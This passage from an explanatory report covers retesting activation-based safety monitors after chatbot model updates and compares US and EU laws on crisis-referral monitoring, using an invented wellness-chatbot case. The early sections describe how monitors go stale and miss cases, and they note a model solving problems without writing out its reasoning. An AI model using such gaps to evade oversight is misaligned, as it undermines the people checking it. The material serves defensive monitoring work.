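Engineers should therefore treat a monitor as part of the model version they trained it on, and test the two together before release. For this they need a stored set of messages labelled harmful or harmless. A monitor set to flag 1% of harmless messages should flag about ten in 1,000. Chance could account for any count from four to 17, but 30 would be a clear warning that the monitor's behaviour has changed. A hundred harmful messages are enough to detect a fall in recall from 74% to 37%, but not a fall of only a few points.

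The harmless messages used to reset a threshold should resemble those the service receives. Shire and Kim cite another team's finding that resetting a threshold restores the false alarm rate only if the messages come from the population for which engineers validated the old threshold. A wellbeing chatbot would need ordinary messages about grief, tiredness and sad songs, because a threshold based on questions about spreadsheets could produce far too many false alarms.

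Engineers can check for a shifted threshold without new labels by comparing how many stored harmless messages the monitor flags before and after the update. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, this check caught 93.6% of the cases in which the false alarm rate had doubled or halved, compared with 1.9% for a rule based on Duan's AUC criteria. It gave a false warning in 11.4% of the other cases. If a monitor fails the check, engineers can first reset the threshold and then measure recall on the labelled harmful messages. If recall is still too low, they can try mapping the activations or retraining the monitor. A company that releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor can, would have to automate all of these steps.

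A sudden fall in flags after a release may be caused by a fault in the monitor. Engineers can replay the previous week's messages through both versions of the chatbot to rule out a change in users' behaviour. A classifier that reads only text provides another check because it does not depend on the chatbot's activations. If its flags hold steady while the activation monitor's flags fall sharply, the monitor is the more likely cause.

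A deployer that uses a model through an ordinary API usually can't see the model's activations, so it depends on the developer to do this work. A clinic that runs an open model on its own computers can do the work itself, and should retest any activation monitor after fine-tuning the model on its leaflets.

Researchers are also trying to build monitors that keep working when the model changes. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) presents a method that represents each message by how closely its activations resemble those of several hundred fixed examples. Engineers run the same examples through a new model and can then use the old monitor on it without any new labels. On one dataset of unsafe replies, the monitors' AUC averaged 0.949 on the models they were trained for and 0.864 after a move to a different model.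 The method held up better than standard monitors after updates, but it failed for some tasks and models, so engineers still need to retest.

### Activation monitors in live services

None of these studies tested a monitor in a commercial service, but companies do use activation monitors. Shire and Kim cite research that informed their use against misuse in public versions of Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as "Layer 0" of the system that monitors the company's internal use of AI. The later layers are an AI reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and human responders. If these layers examined only what the activation monitors had flagged, they would never see the cases a stale monitor missed. Also sending the AI reviewer a random sample of unflagged conversations would reduce this risk.

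Developers have a growing reason to read models' activations. Anthropic's interpretability team found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only a model's text may miss more (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic now runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are "poorly understood". Anthropic's translation tools depend on a model's activations, so they presumably need retesting after each update too.

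## Laws that require monitoring after launch

Companies have mostly decided for themselves whether to retest a chatbot and its monitors after an update. Guidance such as NIST AI 800-4 isn't binding. California, New York, the European Union and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have binding rules, but many of these don't apply to ordinary chatbots or haven't taken effect yet.

An invented case shows how these laws differ. A small company offers a wellness chatbot for stress and sleep to adults and teenagers in California, New York and the EU. The chatbot uses a large supplier's model through an alias. After the supplier updates the model, the chatbot still answers kindly when someone mentions suicide, but it no longer suggests a hotline.

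| Rules | Start date | Cover the wellness chatbot? | Cover a general-purpose chatbot? | Require a check after the update? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Yes | Probably | No |
| California, SB 1119 | Mostly July 1, 2027 | Yes, if it admits children | Probably, if it admits children | Yes, if the update is substantial |
| New York, first law | November 5, 2025 | Probably | Perhaps not | Not explicitly |
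| New York, second law | January 1, 2027 | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU, high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | Only as a medical device | Generally no | Yes |
| EU, most capable models | August 2, 2025 | Only the supplier's model | Only the model | Only for large-scale risks |
| FDA change control plans | December 2022 | Only as a medical device | Generally no | Yes |

### California's crisis protocols

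California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, video game characters that talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants.

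A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT probably meets the definition, because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims also warns in its summary, *California companion chatbot bill*, that the law may apply to chatbots not designed purely for social use. The duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to users in California. In the example, that is the wellness company, not its supplier.

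An operator may not let the chatbot talk to users without maintaining a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish details of it online. From July 1, 2027, the operator must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referrals it issued in the previous calendar year and describe its protocols. The office will publish the data. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

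After the update, the wellness company still has a protocol on its website, but the chatbot no longer follows it. A court could well decide that the company isn't maintaining the protocol and must restore the referrals or take the chatbot offline. But SB 243 doesn't require anyone to test the chatbot after an update, so the company could break the law for months without knowing. The supplier doesn't have to announce the change either. Lawsuits can't be relied on to reveal the problem, because a user who never saw a hotline number has no reason to think one was missing.

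### What California adds in 2027

In September 2026 California passed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). From July 1, 2027, an operator that lets children use its chatbots must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified one. An update counts as a substantial modification if it "materially changes" the chatbot's "functionality or performance" (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*). The assessment must summarise the results of any tests for harms such as foreseeable physical injury, and the operator must take reasonable measures against the risks it finds.

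The wellness company can't tell whether the supplier's update materially changes the chatbot until it tests the new version. To comply reliably, it would have to pin the model instead of using an alias and include messages about suicide in its tests of any replacement.

Large operators also need an independent audit by January 1, 2029, and every two years after that. They need another before releasing a substantial modification if the risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032, so nobody outside the wellness company would have to check its assessments before then.

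An operator that finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm must either alert a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The text leaves that choice to the operator, although Lecher describes the alert to parents as compulsory. An operator that learns a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations must notify a parent if practicable.

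Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a court counted 2,000 teenagers as affected by the missing hotline, the company could owe up to $10 million for negligence. Families can sue if a faulty crisis protocol harms their child, but only public prosecutors can sue over a missing risk assessment.

SB 1119 also requires reasonable measures to prevent excessive flattery of children. But the law appears to leave a six-month gap in existing protections. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. The law sets no start date for this deletion, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The replacement protections, which include usage reminders and default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day, start on July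 1, 2027.

### Where New York differs

New York's first law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), makes it illegal to provide an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. The law requires "reasonable efforts", which arguably include checking that the protocol still works after an update. Operators don't have to report anything to the state.

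Only the attorney general can enforce this law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day that go into a suicide prevention fund (New York State Senate, *Enforcement*, 2025). If the wellness company took 60 days to notice the missing hotline, it could owe $900,000, but only if the attorney general found out. Users have no right to sue under this law (National Law Review, *New York Enacts Legislation Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and AI Companions*).

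New York's law also covers fewer chatbots than California's. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) describes an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a human-like relationship. The system must remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A wellness chatbot that asks users each morning how they feel probably qualifies, but a general-purpose chatbot that waits for users to mention their feelings may not, even if some confide in it every day.

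A second New York law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, does cover general-purpose chatbots. The law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), bans 12 kinds of features, including flattery, for minors and for users whose age the operator has not checked. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation. The law bans output that promotes or facilitates suicide, but it doesn't require referrals or monitoring, so a chatbot that merely stopped suggesting hotlines would not violate it.

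### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act sets more detailed monitoring duties, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 72 requires the provider of such a system to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider uses the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, including malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes a likely causal link with its system, and generally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. The provider must then investigate and correct the fault. Deployers must also monitor the system, and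 suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Breaches of most of the Act's duties on providers and deployers can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but shortly before then an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for uses on the Act's own list, and August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Listed systems already on the market by December 2, 2027, will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), the rules were delayed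 so that the necessary standards and support would be ready first.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter, so the delay does not formally apply to them. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and until those rules apply, the monitoring duties have practically nothing to cover.

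A chatbot for stress and sleep isn't on the high-risk list, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so these articles wouldn't require anyone to notice or report the missing hotline, even after 2027. If the company sold the chatbot as a treatment for depression, it would probably be a medical device and become high-risk in August 2028. Most injuries would then be reported under the EU's existing medical device law, because Article 73 requires reports on such devices only for breaches of fundamental rights.

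A general-purpose chatbot used for personal advice usually falls outside the high-risk category too. The July amendment made the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including regulated products such as medical devices. The AI Office will receive serious-incident reports from the companies it supervises, but this change doesn't make ChatGPT high-risk.

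### The EU's code for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate duties for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required these companies to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The office gained the power to fine the companies in August 2026.

A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to monitoring their models after release, for example by collecting user feedback and giving independent evaluators access. They must send a first report within 10 days if a model is involved in a death and within 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. OpenAI, Anthropic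 and Google signed, but Meta refused.

The code concentrates on large-scale risks, namely weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. Monitoring designed for these risks would probably not detect a missing hotline in one company's app. If a user died, the supplier might have to report the death, but it would probably not know about it unless the wellness company or the user's family told the supplier.

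The Act also makes suppliers keep their technical documentation up to date for companies that build on their models. This could have helped a customer in NEDA's position learn that a supplier had changed something. But the documentation describes the model in general, and the supplier needn't mention that the model now suggests hotlines less often.

### The FDA's advance approval of updates

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. A major change to a device normally needs a new review, which is impractical for AI systems that change every few months. Since December 2022, section 515C of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without another review. FDA guidance, finalised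 in December 2024, recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of each planned change;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, with pass marks set in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.

Suppose the FDA had authorised the wellness chatbot as a treatment for depression, with a plan that allowed a new model only if the chatbot referred users to a crisis service in at least 99% of test conversations about suicide. If the updated model made the referral in only 60%, the manufacturer couldn't release it under the plan. The manufacturer would again need a pinned version.

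Manufacturers must generally report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to within 30 days of learning of them. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The missing hotline might count as such a malfunction, so the manufacturer could have to report it before anyone is hurt. None of the other rules described here clearly requires reporting before harm occurs. If a manufacturer makes a major change without approval, the FDA can issue a warning letter or ask a court to stop sales.

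These rules don't help users of the wellness chatbot, because the FDA generally doesn't apply them to low-risk products that claim only to support a healthy lifestyle. General-purpose chatbots are also usually exempt from the device rules because their makers don't sell them as treatments, even though many people use them that way.

The FDA has been considering what to require of generative AI. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response, but the request created no new duties. In November its digital health advisers discussed generative AI devices for mental health, including a hypothetical therapy chatbot for adults with depression. The agency had not authorised any such device at the time. In December it announced the TEMPO pilot, in which selected companies can offer certain digital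 health devices, including some for behavioural health, before authorisation if they collect and share data on real-world performance.

General consumer law can cover some chatbots that these specialised rules miss. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Such lawsuits come only after the alleged harm. None of the four sets of rules settles when a company should report a dangerous user to the police, which is the question in the Canadian dispute.

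### Compliance cost

An industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet opposed SB 243, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. The wellness company could easily check for the missing hotline by sending the chatbot the same 50 messages after every update. A documented risk assessment for each substantial update takes far more work, although SB 1119 allows one assessment to cover several similar chatbots. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that SB 243 could also lead to significant damages claims. If a court treated 3,000 missed referrals as separate violations, and all the users could prove an injury, the minimum damages would be $3 million.

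The rules could also delay repairs. SB 1119 has no exception for urgent fixes, so if restoring the hotline materially changed the chatbot, the company would have to assess the risks before releasing the repair. Going back to a version it had already assessed should be quicker, if the supplier still offers that version. A change control plan handles this better because the manufacturer can get likely repairs approved in advance.

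### Privacy

A service can't detect suicidal thoughts without examining intimate conversations. SB 243 excludes personal information from the annual reports, but SB 1119 requires operators to keep some records for at least three years. These include conversations that indicate a risk of self-harm, once the operator has warned a child that it is notifying a parent. The records could help a family or a court find out what happened, but they could also leak or be sold.

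The bankruptcy of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, shows that this danger is real. Its records include conversations about users' mental health and relationships. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). An auction due on December 1 was to include chat histories and personal data from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors (News 12's *States warn Character.AI auction could expose sensitive chats involving children* (2026)). A law that makes companies keep sensitive chats should also limit who can read them and what happens to them if the company fails.

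### Counting referrals instead of outcomes

California's annual report counts the hotline referrals a chatbot issues, but not how many people needed a referral or whether the referrals helped. Suppose the wellness chatbot normally issues 1,000 referrals a month, and the update stops them on October 1, 2027. The total for the year would fall from 12,000 to 9,000, and the state would learn of this only in the 2028 report. If the chatbot had a third more users that year, it would have issued about 12,000 referrals in the first nine months, and the total would look normal.

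An earlier version of SB 243 would have made the fault easier to find. It would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself, and to undergo regular outside audits, according to another California Legislature analysis. In the example with more users, the company would have reported about 16,000 detections but only 12,000 referrals. This comparison works only if a separate classifier detects the suicidal thoughts. If the model itself decides who is suicidal, an update could reduce both numbers together.

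The final law still requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". But the report may include only the referral count and a description of the protocols, not the results of those measurements. California could improve the report by requiring operators to run standard test messages after every model update and report the share that led to a referral. To learn whether referrals help, researchers would have to ask users who agreed to be contacted whether they called the hotline and, if so, what happened.
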